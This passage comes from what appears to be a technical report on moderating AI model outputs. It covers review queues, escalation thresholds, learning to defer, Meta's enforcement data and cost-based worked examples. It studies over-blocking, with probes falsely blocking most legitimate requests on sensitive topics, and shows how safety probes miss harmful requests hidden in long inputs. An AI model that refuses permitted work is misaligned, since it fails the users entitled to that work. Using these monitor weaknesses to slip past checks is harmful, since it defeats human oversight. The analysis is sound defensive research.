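The possible threat ranks last by probability but second by harm prevented per minute. A reviewer who has four minutes and works in order of probability reads the demeaning messages and the plan, which prevents harm equal to 10.6 false blocks. If the reviewer works in order of harm prevented per minute, they read the plan and the possible threat instead, which prevents harm equal to 16.1 false blocks.

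A queue ordered only by value can leave minor cases waiting forever. For reports that needed a fast answer, Makhijani and colleagues tested a priority score that rises with waiting time:

$$\text{priority} = p_{\text{escalate}} + \alpha \cdot \text{commit}(t)$$

In this formula, $p_{\text{escalate}}$ is the predicted chance that a case needs urgent handling, $t$ is the time the case has waited, and $\text{commit}(t)$ increases with $t$. A larger $\alpha$ led to fewer missed deadlines but longer waits for urgent cases.

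Ranking whole queues can also waste reviews. In another simulation, most of the valuable cases were in groups A and C. When reviewers were scarce, working through A, then B, then C prevented more harm than giving 60% of the work to A and C together and 40% to B. With more reviewers, the 60/40 split did better, because the strict order sent people to B before they reached C. A single list ordered by harm prevented per minute avoids this problem if reviewers have the skills to take any case on it.

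### What happens while a case waits

The system has to do something with an exchange before a reviewer reaches it. Let $F_w$ be the harm of holding a permitted reply for the expected wait, and $M_w$ the harm that a violation would do in that time and that later action couldn't undo. Holding is better when

$$p > \frac{F_w}{F_w + M_w}$$

A chat reply that arrives three hours late is often useless, so $F_w$ can be close to the loss from a full block. Nobody can take back a working exploit after delivery, so $M_w$ is close to the full loss from a miss. $M_w$ is much smaller for demeaning messages, because a warning can still discourage the next one.

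Applied to the invented policy, this gives a default for each tier:

| Suspected tier | Reply while the case waits | Account | If nobody reviews it in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | Deliver and log | No change | Close the case |
| 2, moderate | Deliver with a notice | No change | Close the case, but count repeated flags |
| 3, serious | Hold, and tell the user | No change after one flag | Use the ordinary pass-or-block threshold |
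| 4, severe | Withhold | Limit the feature involved | Keep withholding and alert a senior reviewer |

Limiting an account makes sense when the user could just try again. The limit should be narrow and easy to reverse, such as switching off help with code, because the user may have done nothing wrong. At Meta, people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Self-harm cases need an exception because silence could endanger a person in crisis. The system can replace a harmful reply with details of a crisis service. For some dual-use requests, a developer can pass the exchange to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, so the user gets an answer without waiting.

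The interim action also affects the order of the queue. If the system holds the possible threat from the earlier table, the hold prevents harm for now, so a review mainly spares a harmless user a longer wait. The value of reviewing that case falls from 7.2 to 0.11, which puts it last. But there is a 96% chance that the user did nothing wrong, so held cases need their own review deadline.

### How much review can reduce errors

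Reviewing a classifier's least confident answers helps only if that is where its mistakes are. Hu tested this on the balanced Safety-Flag benchmark by ranking each model's answers by confidence and removing the least confident, as if they had gone to a reviewer. The table gives the error rate on the remaining answers. The last column, calculated from those rates, gives the share of all errors that fell in the least confident half.

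| Model | No review | 20% reviewed | 50% reviewed | Errors in the reviewed half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% | 64% |

Removing the least confident half of the answers lowered the error rate by 7.4 points for OLMo and by up to 13.5 points for Mistral, while removing half at random would leave it unchanged on average. Hu attributes the variation to how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which calibration doesn't measure. OLMo's calibration error was almost the lowest of the six, but it was often confident when it was wrong. Temperature scaling can't improve the separation because it keeps the answers in the same order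 of confidence.

The share of a model's errors that reviewers would see is a better guide than the drop in error rate to whether its confidence can be used to choose cases for review. Llama's error rate fell by 13.2 points, nearly as much as Mistral's, largely because Llama made so many errors to begin with. Only 64% of those errors were in the half of cases where it was less confident.

Sending more answers to review also has diminishing returns. For Qwen2.5-32B, the least-confident 20% of answers contained 57% of the errors, and the next 30% contained another 27%. The test didn't involve any reviewers, so the figures don't account for reviewer mistakes. If reviewers were wrong on 5% of the half they read, Gemma's overall error rate would be 6.7%.

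Disagreement between models is another possible signal. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) sorts cases by whether several models reach the same conclusion and whether they give similar reasons. It found that this was better at identifying items on which human annotators disagreed than measuring only how much the models disagreed. One reviewer's answer may be least reliable on such items, so they may need two reviewers.

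### Learning when to escalate

A developer can train a second model to predict when the classifier is wrong, instead of relying on a single confidence score. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) does this for nine language models that moderate text and videos. The predictor is a linear model that uses the probabilities of the possible answers, the language model's stated confidence, and two special answers, one for insufficient evidence and one for an unclear policy. The system escalates a case when the predicted chance of a correct answer falls below a threshold.

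Bachar and colleagues also suggest using the two special answers to send cases with insufficient evidence to senior reviewers, and to prompt policy changes or further training where definitions are unclear.

On text, the predictor made far better use of reviews. With GPT-4o mini as the moderator, it escalated 148 cases, while the best simple confidence rule escalated 331. Based on the published accuracy scores, the predictor caught about 105 of the moderator's 150 errors, and the simple rule caught about 117. So about 71% of the predictor's escalations were real errors, compared with about 35% for the simple rule.

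The paper reports that this cut the expected cost from $132 to $38, but that overstates the saving. Its cost formula adds a charge for each missed error and subtracts the same amount for each caught one, so it counts the benefit of catching an error twice. The researchers set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of a mistake. If a mistake costs 1 and each cost is counted once, the total is about 140 for the predictor, 245 for the simple rule, and 150 for trusting every answer. The predictor is still clearly better than the simple rule, but only slightly better than no review, because reviews are so expensive in this setup.

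Results on videos were mixed. For two open models, the predictor's cost was about the same as a simple rule's. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the predictor reduced escalations from 90 to 20 but ranked errors less well than the simple rules did.

Bachar and colleagues also acknowledge that they weighted every mistake equally, although real mistakes vary in severity. Under a policy with severity tiers, the developer would multiply the predicted chance of an error by the harm it would do. The probe's score could be another input to the predictor, though nobody appears to have tested this.

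A predictor of the classifier's errors leaves out half of the comparison, because the reviewer may find the same cases hard. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, work out when to hand a decision over. If all errors cost the same and a review costs nothing, the system should defer when

$$P(\text{reviewer is right} \mid x) \ge \max_y P(y \mid x)$$

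The right-hand side is the chance that the classifier's best answer to case $x$ is correct. The band formulas use average error rates for the second stage, whereas this rule lets the reviewer's accuracy vary from case to case.

Their main result is a way to learn the classifier and the rule together. It adds "defer" to the list of possible answers and trains on the loss

$$L = -\log q_y - \mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log q_{\text{defer}}$$

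Here $y$ is the correct label, $m$ is the reviewer's answer, and $q_y$ and $q_{\text{defer}}$ are the shares the model gives to the correct label and to deferring. The second term counts only when the reviewer was right, so the model learns to defer on cases where reviewers tend to be right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising the average loss gives the best possible rule if the model is flexible enough to represent it, but a linear probe may not be flexible enough.

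In one test, people labelled images with 95.2% accuracy on average, but 91.0% on cats and 97.8% on horses. A classifier trained to defer some images to them reached a combined accuracy of 96.3%. Comparing separately trained confidence estimates for the classifier and the people to decide who labelled each image gave 95.1%.

On tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, the two approaches did about equally well with simulated reviewers. The classifier alone wrongly flagged tweets in African American English more often than other tweets, by 23 percentage points. Adding a reviewer who was equally accurate on both groups and deferring cases by comparing confidence widened the gap to 45 points. Mozannar and Sontag's method didn't narrow the gap much. The developer therefore has to compare the whole system's decisions across groups, even when reviewers are equally accurate on each.

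Both methods need cases that have the reviewer's answer and a more trustworthy label, so the developer has to get a second opinion on some of them. The basic method also doesn't account for how many cases reviewers can handle. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites later work on deferring to several experts and on controlling how the workload is shared.

### Meta's change in 2025

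The changes Meta announced in January 2025, discussed earlier, also route cases by severity tier. The company focused its automated searches on illegal content and severe violations, and relied more on users' reports for milder ones. It also raised the thresholds for automatic removal and, in some cases, required several layers of review before removing content.

Removals have become more accurate since December 2024, when one or two in ten may have been mistakes. In the third quarter of 2025, more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of June 2026.

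The effect on missed violations is harder to judge. Meta estimates prevalence, the share of content views that involve a violation. In the first quarter of 2025, bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and most other categories stayed about the same. Violent and graphic content rose much more over the following 18 months:

| Period | Prevalence on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
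|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing, and work to reduce mistaken removals |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mostly changes to reviewers' training and workflow |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Prevalence roughly tripled in total, but the change in training affected how reviewers labelled the samples used to measure it. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives the same reason for an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram. The figures therefore can't show how much of the increase came from the new routing.

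The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) warned that Meta's enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas, including hate speech and incitement to violence. Meta has since reported little change in most categories, by its own measurements. SMEX objected that user reports are less reliable than automated enforcement, and that new definitions of a violation make the 2025 figures hard to compare with earlier ones. EFF, a digital rights group, said that less automated flagging and more staff for appeals were positive in theory, but condemned the changes to the hate speech rules that came with them.

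Meta's proactive detection of bullying also dropped by 20%, according to Social Media Today. Looking for fewer violations can explain a fall in the number of mistakes, but it can't by itself explain a fall in the share of removals that are wrong. Higher thresholds can, because they limit removals to the clearest cases. Neither the number of mistakes nor the share of wrong removals accounts for violations that stay up.

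An AI developer would have trouble copying this approach. Someone who receives an abusive post can report it, but a user who asks for ransomware and gets it has no reason to report the response. In categories like that, the developer needs automated detection or random checks even for the milder tiers.

### What reviewed cases leave out

Reviewers' decisions often become training labels, but they cover only the cases that the system sent for review. In the earlier harassment example, reviewers who read only the flagged exchanges would find violations in 15% of them, compared with 0.2% of all traffic. The 30 violations that the probe missed have no labels, so its miss rate appears to be zero. Retraining on these labels gives the probe more examples of the violations it already finds. Exchanges that score above a block threshold also go unreviewed, so false blocks stay hidden unless users appeal.

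One reason Facebook (2019) gave for measuring prevalence is that people sometimes see harmful content mainly because nobody detected or reported it, and counting removals can't reveal that. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes a separate sample of content that the company has already acted on. Two people may label each item, with a third settling disagreements. Reviewing this sample can reveal wrong removals, but finding harmful content the company missed requires a sample of everything people see.

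The developer can correct for this by giving every exchange some chance of review and weighting each label by the number of exchanges it represents, as in the earlier estimate of the base rate. The same weights apply when the developer retrains the probe. Weighting can't correct for exchanges that had no chance of selection, so the developer needs a random sample from below the pass threshold and another from above the block threshold.

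Random reviews use up capacity. Suppose a team that reads 500 cases a day sets aside 50 for random exchanges that the probe didn't flag. In the harassment example, the 1,500 random cases read each month would contain about 0.5 violations on average, so in most months the team would find none. Sampling by score and screening with a language model, as described earlier, would find more. Reviewers should see the random cases unmarked in the ordinary queue, so that they judge them the same way as the others.

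Lykouris and Weng treat a label's value for later decisions as a separate reason to review a case. When their algorithm can't yet determine whether a type of post is harmful on average, it puts a post of that type in a special queue that reviewers handle first. The queue never holds more than one post, which limits how much of the reviewers' time it takes. Without this queue, the system can keep making the same wrong decision about a type of post because it never collects the labels that would correct it.

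Resolved cases can also improve a language-model classifier without retraining. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems*, tested a moderator that looks up ten relevant items from past labelled cases before it answers. It chose the exact category for 82.1% of 1,500 examples, compared with 46.7% without the retrieved items. Its false positive rate on harmless examples rose from 6.4% to 7.1%, a difference of about four examples. The collection should include cases from the random samples as well as escalated cases, because escalated cases alone would have the same gaps as the probe's training labels.

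## A worked example with three categories

It is hard to see from the formulas alone how base rates, error rates and the severity of each error interact. The example below works from three policy rules to the number of exchanges that need second-stage review each day. Every input is illustrative.

Under the policy, the developer must block practical help with building a weapon that could kill many people, messages that encourage someone to harm themselves, and messages written to demean a private person. Each category has a single severity tier, so every miss within it has the same weight. The policy owners count a miss as equal to 1,000 false blocks for weapons, 100 for self-harm and 4 for demeaning messages. The service handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day. Escalating an exchange to the second stage counts as 0.01 false blocks, and that stage wrongly flags 2% of permitted exchanges and misses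 10% of violations.

Each category has its own probe. The score here is the probe's weighted sum before the step that squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. For permitted content it follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For violating content the mean is 3 and the spread is the same. Dividing one curve by the other gives the likelihood ratio of a score $x$:

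$$L(x) = \frac{e^{-(x-3)^2/2}}{e^{-x^2/2}} = e^{3x-4.5}, \qquad x = \frac{\ln L + 4.5}{3}$$

### From costs to cut-offs

For weapons help, the two-threshold formulas give a pass threshold of 0.03/900.02, or 0.0033%, and a block threshold of 0.97/100.98, or 0.96%. To find the matching scores, the developer converts both to odds and divides by the base-rate odds of 1 to 99,999. The resulting likelihood ratios are 3.3 and 970, which correspond to scores of 1.90 and 3.79.

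About 2.9% of permitted exchanges score between those cut-offs and go to the second stage. Another 75 permitted exchanges a day score above 3.79, and the system blocks them immediately. Of the ten violations, on average 1.4 score too low and pass, 2.1 score high enough to be blocked immediately, and 6.5 go to the second stage, which misses 0.65 on average.

| | Weapons help | Self-harm encouragement | Harassment |
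|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (assumed) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Miss cost (assumed) | 1,000 | 100 | 4 |
| Violations a day | 10 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Pass below this probability | 0.0033% | 0.033% | 0.83% |
| Block above this probability | 0.96% | 8.8% | 70% |
| Likelihood ratio at the pass threshold | 3.3 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Likelihood ratio at the block threshold | 970 | 194 | 234 |
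| Score at the pass threshold | 1.90 | 1.36 | 1.44 |
| Score at the block threshold | 3.79 | 3.26 | 3.32 |
| Share of permitted traffic escalated | 2.9% | 8.6% | 7.5% |
| Exchanges escalated a day | 28,600 | 85,800 | 79,800 |
| False blocks by the probe alone | 75 | 566 | 448 |
| False blocks by the second stage | 571 | 1,711 | 1,484 |
| Misses by the probe | 1.4 | 25.5 | 590 |
| Misses by the second stage | 0.65 | 27.5 | 566 |

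The second stage gets about 194,000 cases a day, or 2.2 a second. It would need fewer calls if some exchanges fell in two bands and one call could judge both categories. A language model can handle this volume, but human review would require about 390 people, each reading 500 cases a day.

The total harm from errors and escalations is equivalent to 18,700 false blocks a day, compared with 100,000 for passing everything and about 46,400 for using a single threshold per category with no second stage. More than three-quarters of the remaining false blocks come from the second stage, so that is the first place to look for reductions.

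The probes don't need to give exact probabilities because the decision depends only on which side of each threshold a case falls, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out for Chow's rule. A weapons exchange with a 2% chance of being a violation gets the same treatment as one with a 60% chance. The example also assigns the same penalty to escalating permitted and violating exchanges. The general rule in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) allows different penalties, but these would change little here because more than nine in ten escalated exchanges are permitted.

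### Why the gravest category escalates least

Weapons help has by far the highest miss cost, yet it sends the fewest exchanges to the second stage. When the price of a call is small compared with the miss cost, the likelihood ratio needed for escalation is roughly

$$L \approx \frac{r+Fa}{(1-m)\,M\,b} = \frac{0.033}{M\,b}$$

The miss cost $M$ and the base rate $b$ appear only as a product, which is the expected harm of passing an average exchange unread. Over a day, passing everything would do 10,000 units of harm in weapons help, 50,000 in self-harm encouragement and 40,000 in harassment. Self-harm encouragement therefore has the most escalated traffic and weapons help the least. A weapons violation is 250 times as harmful as a harassment violation but 1,000 times rarer. The miss cost for weapons help would have to be about 5,000 for that category to escalate as much traffic as self-harm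 encouragement.

The system does more to catch weapons violations than the others, escalating about 4,400 exchanges for each one that reaches the second stage, compared with about 310 for self-harm and 14 for harassment. But it still misses two weapons violations a day, or a fifth of them, compared with about a ninth of the violations in the other categories.

### Comparing the inputs with real systems

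The most important assumption is the separation of 3 between the two score distributions. With that separation, a probe that flags 1% of permitted content catches 75% of violations. One real system comes close to that rate, although it isn't a probe. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a monitor in which Claude writes a short safety assessment after each response. At a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor caught 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The monitor flags conversations for later investigation and doesn't block anything.

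McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% at the same false positive rate, which corresponds to a separation of only about 2.15. If the separation in the example were 2, escalation would rise to 5.5% of permitted traffic for weapons, 21% for self-harm and 18% for harassment. The weapons probe would let through 3.5 of the ten violations, up from 1.4. A developer should therefore measure the separation before spending much time on the exact costs.

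The second stage's assumed miss rate of 10% is plausible for a prompted model. In the cyber tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% of short attacks and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16%. The assumed false positive rate of 2% may be too low. Pro flagged 0.2% of ordinary requests but 6.7% of harmless security questions, and escalated exchanges are probably more like the security questions. If the false positive rate were 10%, escalating a weapons exchange would be worthwhile only above a score of 2.33, so escalation would fall to about 1% of permitted traffic and the probe would let 2.5 of the ten violations through.

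For weapons, Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that a classifier for nuclear weapons queries caught 94.8% of them in tests, with no false positives. The example's system catches only 80%. However, Anthropic tested the classifier on synthetic prompts, and finding no false positives in a modest test set is weak evidence of a very low error rate. To show with reasonable confidence that a probe wrongly blocks fewer than 75 permitted exchanges in a million, a developer would need to test it on about 40,000 permitted examples without a single false block.

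### If a weapons miss were a hundred times worse

Policy owners who saw two weapons violations a day getting through might decide that a miss cost of 1,000 is too low. Suppose they raise it to 100,000. The lower cut-off falls from 1.90 to 0.37, and the upper from 3.79 to 2.26. About 36% of permitted traffic now scores above the lower cut-off, and about 1.2% scores above the upper one, so the probe alone blocks about 12,000 permitted exchanges a day. Only about 1 in 1,560 of the exchanges it blocks is a violation.

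As with the severe tier earlier, the formula blocks these exchanges rather than escalating them because the second stage misses a tenth of violations. At the new block threshold, an exchange has a 0.0097% chance of being a violation, but the expected harm from missing a violation after escalation equals the harm of 0.97 false blocks.

Including the second stage's errors, the system would wrongly block about 1.9% of permitted exchanges for this category alone. If those errors fell at random, a user with ten harmless exchanges would have a 17% chance of at least one false block. By comparison, Anthropic says the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which it tuned conservatively, trigger in under 5% of sessions on average.

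The developer could forbid the probe to block anything by itself, improve the second stage, or do both:

| Design, with a miss cost of 100,000 | Escalated a day | False blocks a day | Misses a day | Expected harm a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both thresholds from the formulas | 345,000 | 18,900 | 0.27 | 49,000 |
| No blocking on the probe alone | 357,000 | 7,100 | 1.04 | 114,500 |
| Second-stage miss rate cut to 1% | 368,000 | 8,600 | 0.09 | 21,200 |
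| Both changes | 369,000 | 7,400 | 0.14 | 24,900 |

The ban alone is a mistake by the policy owners' numbers. Each day it prevents about 11,800 false blocks but adds 0.77 misses, or one miss for every 15,000 or so false blocks prevented. Anyone who supports the ban must either consider a miss less harmful than 15,000 false blocks or have a reason that the formula leaves out.

One good reason is distrust of the score. The calculation assumes that permitted scores follow a normal curve and that false blocks are spread evenly across users, but in practice those blocks might fall mainly on chemists and biologists. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The ban would also look better in a system like theirs, which uses the probe's score in the final decision, whereas the example's second stage ignores it.

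Improving the second stage reduces both kinds of error. With a miss rate of 1%, the block cut-off rises to 3.02 and the probe alone blocks only about 1,240 permitted exchanges a day. The better classifier would be worth eight times the price per call. McKenzie and colleagues suggest spending the money that probes save on larger fine-tuned models or human review, though people couldn't read a third of all traffic. An August 2026 update by Anthropic cut biology-related fallbacks from Fable 5 to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests, so improvements of this size may be possible, at least for false positives.

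### Half the escalation capacity

Suppose the miss cost for weapons is back at 1,000, but the second stage can handle only half as many cases, about 97,000 a day. The developer raises the escalation cost shared by all three categories until the volume fits, at about 0.064.

| | Weapons help | Self-harm encouragement | Harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at the pass threshold | 1.90 → 2.24 | 1.36 → 1.71 | 1.44 → 1.78 |
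| Score at the block threshold | 3.79 → 3.77 | 3.26 → 3.23 | 3.32 → 3.26 |
| Exchanges escalated a day | 28,600 → 12,400 | 85,800 → 43,500 | 79,800 → 41,200 |
| False blocks a day | 646 → 328 | 2,277 → 1,475 | 1,931 → 1,280 |
| Misses a day | 2.0 → 2.8 | 53 → 74 | 1,156 → 1,610 |

Almost all the movement is in the pass thresholds. Their numerator is the escalation cost plus 0.02, so it rises from 0.03 to 0.084. For the block thresholds, the developer subtracts the escalation cost from 0.98, and the result falls only from 0.97 to 0.92. Weapons help loses the largest share of its reviews, 57%, because its pass threshold is further out on the normal curve. The same shift there removes a larger share of the permitted exchanges above the threshold.

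Halving the capacity raises total harm by only about 10%, because the lost calls are the ones that prevented the least harm. The proportional saving in computation is much larger. *Escalate or Close* (2026), which screens web requests for attacks, gives a simple way to compare the computation used by each stage. If a system escalates 5% of harmless traffic, the second stage uses more than the first once one of its calls takes more than 20 times the computation of a first-stage call. The example here escalates nearly 20%, so the threshold is about five times. A probe takes very little computation, so halving the second-stage calls nearly halves the total.

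A developer who finds the extra misses unacceptable could add a middle stage that takes little compute, but that stage can drop attacks the next one would have caught. *Escalate or Close* tested rules that forwarded the most suspicious 20% of requests to a fast model called Jev. Together, the rules and Jev escalated at least 89% of every attack family held out of training. They escalated 73% of recent exploits, compared with 98% when Jev processed every request, and only 29% of attacks that bypass a login. The rules scored most of those login attacks zero and therefore didn't forward them to Jev.

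### A base rate that is wrong by a factor of ten

The assumed base rate for self-harm encouragement, 1 in 2,000, may be too high. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that the same share of messages, 0.05%, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, but most of those messages come from people in distress, whom the policy permits to ask for help. If one in ten of those messages led to a reply that encouraged self-harm, the true base rate would be 1 in 20,000. OpenAI also warns that, because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly.

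The mistake leaves the probability thresholds of 0.033% and 8.8% unchanged, because they depend only on costs and the second stage's error rates. It does change the score cut-offs, because the developer uses the base rate to convert those probabilities into scores. A tenfold error shifts both cut-offs by $\ln(10)/3$, or 0.77, more than twice as far as halving the capacity moved the pass thresholds. The shift would be the same in any category with this separation. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000, the cut-offs should be 2.13 and 4.02 instead of 1.36 and 3.26. If it is 1 in 200, they should be 0.60 and 2.49.

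| True base rate and cut-offs | Escalated a day | False blocks a day | Misses a day | Expected harm a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000, cut-offs set for 1 in 2,000 | 85,600 | 2,280 | 5.3 | 3,700 |
| 1 in 20,000, correct cut-offs | 16,500 | 360 | 12.9 | 1,800 |
| 1 in 200, cut-offs set for 1 in 2,000 | 87,900 | 2,270 | 530 | 56,100 |
| 1 in 200, correct cut-offs | 269,400 | 11,800 | 188 | 33,300 |

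A developer could hardly detect the error from the volume of escalated exchanges. With the same cut-offs, the second stage gets about 86,000 cases a day if violations are rarer than expected and 88,000 if they are more common, because nearly all of these cases are permitted exchanges either way. The number of real violations it flags is a better signal. That number would be about 25 a day at the lower rate and about 2,500 at the higher one, although a developer would have to separate these from about 1,700 false positives.

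Overestimating the base rate adds harm equal to about 1,900 false blocks a day, and underestimating it adds about 22,800. A developer who can't tell which of two rates is right should therefore lean towards the higher one, provided the second stage has spare capacity. If calls are limited, overestimating does further harm, because the roughly 69,000 unnecessary self-harm calls a day leave fewer for weapons and harassment.

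## Testing thresholds before and after release

The worked example took the probe's error rates as given. A developer has to estimate them from a test set, and the estimate can be wrong because the set is too small or because live traffic differs from it.

### How many examples a test needs

Suppose a probe flags none of $n$ permitted exchanges. If its true false positive rate is $f$, the chance of that result is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

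$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.05% therefore takes a clean run of about 6,000 exchanges. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, uses the same formula to work out that nobody can certify a 5% limit with fewer than 59 permitted examples. Each flag in the test raises the number needed:

| Flags in the test | Upper limit on the false positive rate | Permitted exchanges needed to show a rate below 0.05% |
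|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 6,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 9,500 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 15,500 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 34,000 |

It is better to test more than the minimum number of exchanges, because a good probe can fail a small test by chance. A probe with a true flag rate of 0.02% is well within the limit, but it would fail a test of 6,000 exchanges with no flags allowed 70% of the time. It would pass a test of 34,000 exchanges with up to ten flags allowed about nine times in ten.

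These numbers hold only if the examples are independent, so ten rewordings of one request don't count as ten examples. In one of Gao's tests, on an AI agent that operates business software, only 23 permitted tasks were independent. Even a 10% limit requires 29 independent tasks, so Gao's procedure set no threshold.

Violations are harder to collect than benign examples, so the miss rate is less certain than the false positive rate. If a probe misses 10% of the violations in a test, the 95% interval for its true miss rate is 3% to 22% with 50 violations, 5% to 18% with 100, and 8% to 12% with 1,000. Some developers set the threshold at the fifth percentile of the scores of 100 violations, hoping to miss 5%. The threshold then depends on about five examples, and the true miss rate could plausibly be between 2% and 11%.

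The developer also has to decide what counts as one false alarm. A probe may have many chances to flag a single agent task. Gao calculates that a 5% false positive rate at each step gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent steps and 64% over twenty. If a flag stops the whole task, the developer should set and test the false positive limit per task.

A confidence interval for the false-alarm rate doesn't account for a change in the kind of traffic. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) shows this problem in a guardrail that compares texts for similarity rather than using a probe. For each of two models, its threshold flagged none of the 192 harmless replies used to set it. By the formula, the true rate should have been below about 1.6%. With new request templates and source formats, the same threshold flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9%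 of the other's. Gao found a smaller gap with activation probes on an agent benchmark, where thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20%.

### Legitimate requests on the same topic as violations

*The Entanglement Wall* is the most detailed test of what happens to a probe's threshold when permitted content closely resembles violations. It used pairs of requests on the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate. For example, one request might ask for help adapting a malicious program for an attack, and the other for help analysing it during an authorised investigation. Language models wrote the requests, and the researcher reviewed and labelled all 450 pairs. The main results come from a set of 70 pairs, and three other sets served as checks.

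The study built a probe for each of five open models from 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary harmless ones. Each probe's direction was the difference between the two groups' average activations. Its threshold was the fifth percentile of the scores for another 100 harmful requests.

The probes did well enough on broad test data that a developer relying on those results alone would have released them. All five had an AUROC of at least 0.996, where AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. At their thresholds, the probes detected 94% to 98% of 320 new harmful requests. They also blocked at most 3 of 250 requests from XSTest, a public set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

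On the 70 pairs, ranking accuracy fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. The thresholds still detected at least 94% of the harmful requests, but they blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. On the other three sets, they blocked 47% to 100% of the legitimate requests.

The probes detected some signal of harm, giving the harmful request in a pair the higher score 83% to 93% of the time. But a threshold has to work across all pairs, and a legitimate question about one topic often scored higher than a harmful request about another.

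The study then tested several repairs. The table shows the average of the miss rate and the false-block rate on the 70 pairs, so 50% is no better than chance.

| Approach | Average error |
|---|---|
| Original probes and thresholds | 37–50% |
| Original probes, thresholds refitted on matched pairs | 23–33% |
| Other classifiers trained on the same broad data | 20–41% |
| Probes and thresholds from a larger, reviewed collection | 9–14% |
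| Classifiers trained on matched pairs | 4–11% |

Refitting the threshold helped, but about a quarter to a third of decisions were still wrong because the scores of harmful and legitimate requests overlapped. The other classifiers trained on the broad data blocked at most 21% of legitimate requests, but they detected only 20% to 67% of harmful ones.

Better training data made the largest difference. Probes built from a reviewed collection of 4,082 requests in 43 categories detected 87% to 97% of the harmful requests. They also blocked 13% to 26% of the legitimate ones, although the same thresholds had blocked only 1 of 479 harmless requests in the data used to set them. Classifiers trained directly on matched pairs had the lowest error and still ranked requests well (0.930 to 0.982) on two other sets of pairs. The study tried both approaches on only three of the five models.

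If the error is low after the threshold is refitted, the old threshold was in the wrong place. If the error stays high, no threshold will work well, and the developer needs to retrain the probe on matched examples or let a second stage decide cases on that topic.

The exact rates aren't reliable estimates for live traffic, where far fewer permitted requests have a close harmful counterpart. The requests are synthetic, in English and one turn long. Each request category had only seven legitimate requests in the main set, and even the lowest false-block rate, 48 of 70, has an interval from 56% to 79%. No second person labelled the pairs. A language model used to check them agreed with 94% of the labels, but rated the wording of the two requests as comparable in only 72% of pairs. Simple word-frequency classifiers trained on the pairs also reached a ranking accuracy of about 0.95. Training on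 matched pairs may therefore succeed partly because of habits of phrasing that real users wouldn't share.

### Long inputs

A threshold can also fail because of an input's form. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds using short prompts and built long test inputs by surrounding a short request with whole code repositories. They placed harmful requests at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

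| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Averages in a sliding window, highest kept | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| Highest-scoring tokens only | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |

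On short attacks, the attention probe did nearly as well as the sliding-window probe that the team selected. It also flagged no harmless long inputs, which would look like a strength in a test with no long attacks. But its token weights must add up to 1, so hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can outweigh a short harmful request.

Training on long inputs fixed this at 22 times the training cost, because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory. Changing how the probe combines token scores worked nearly as well with short training examples. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, found another design that worked. That search used some long inputs to choose between designs, so its result is a less strict test of how well the probe handles unfamiliar lengths.

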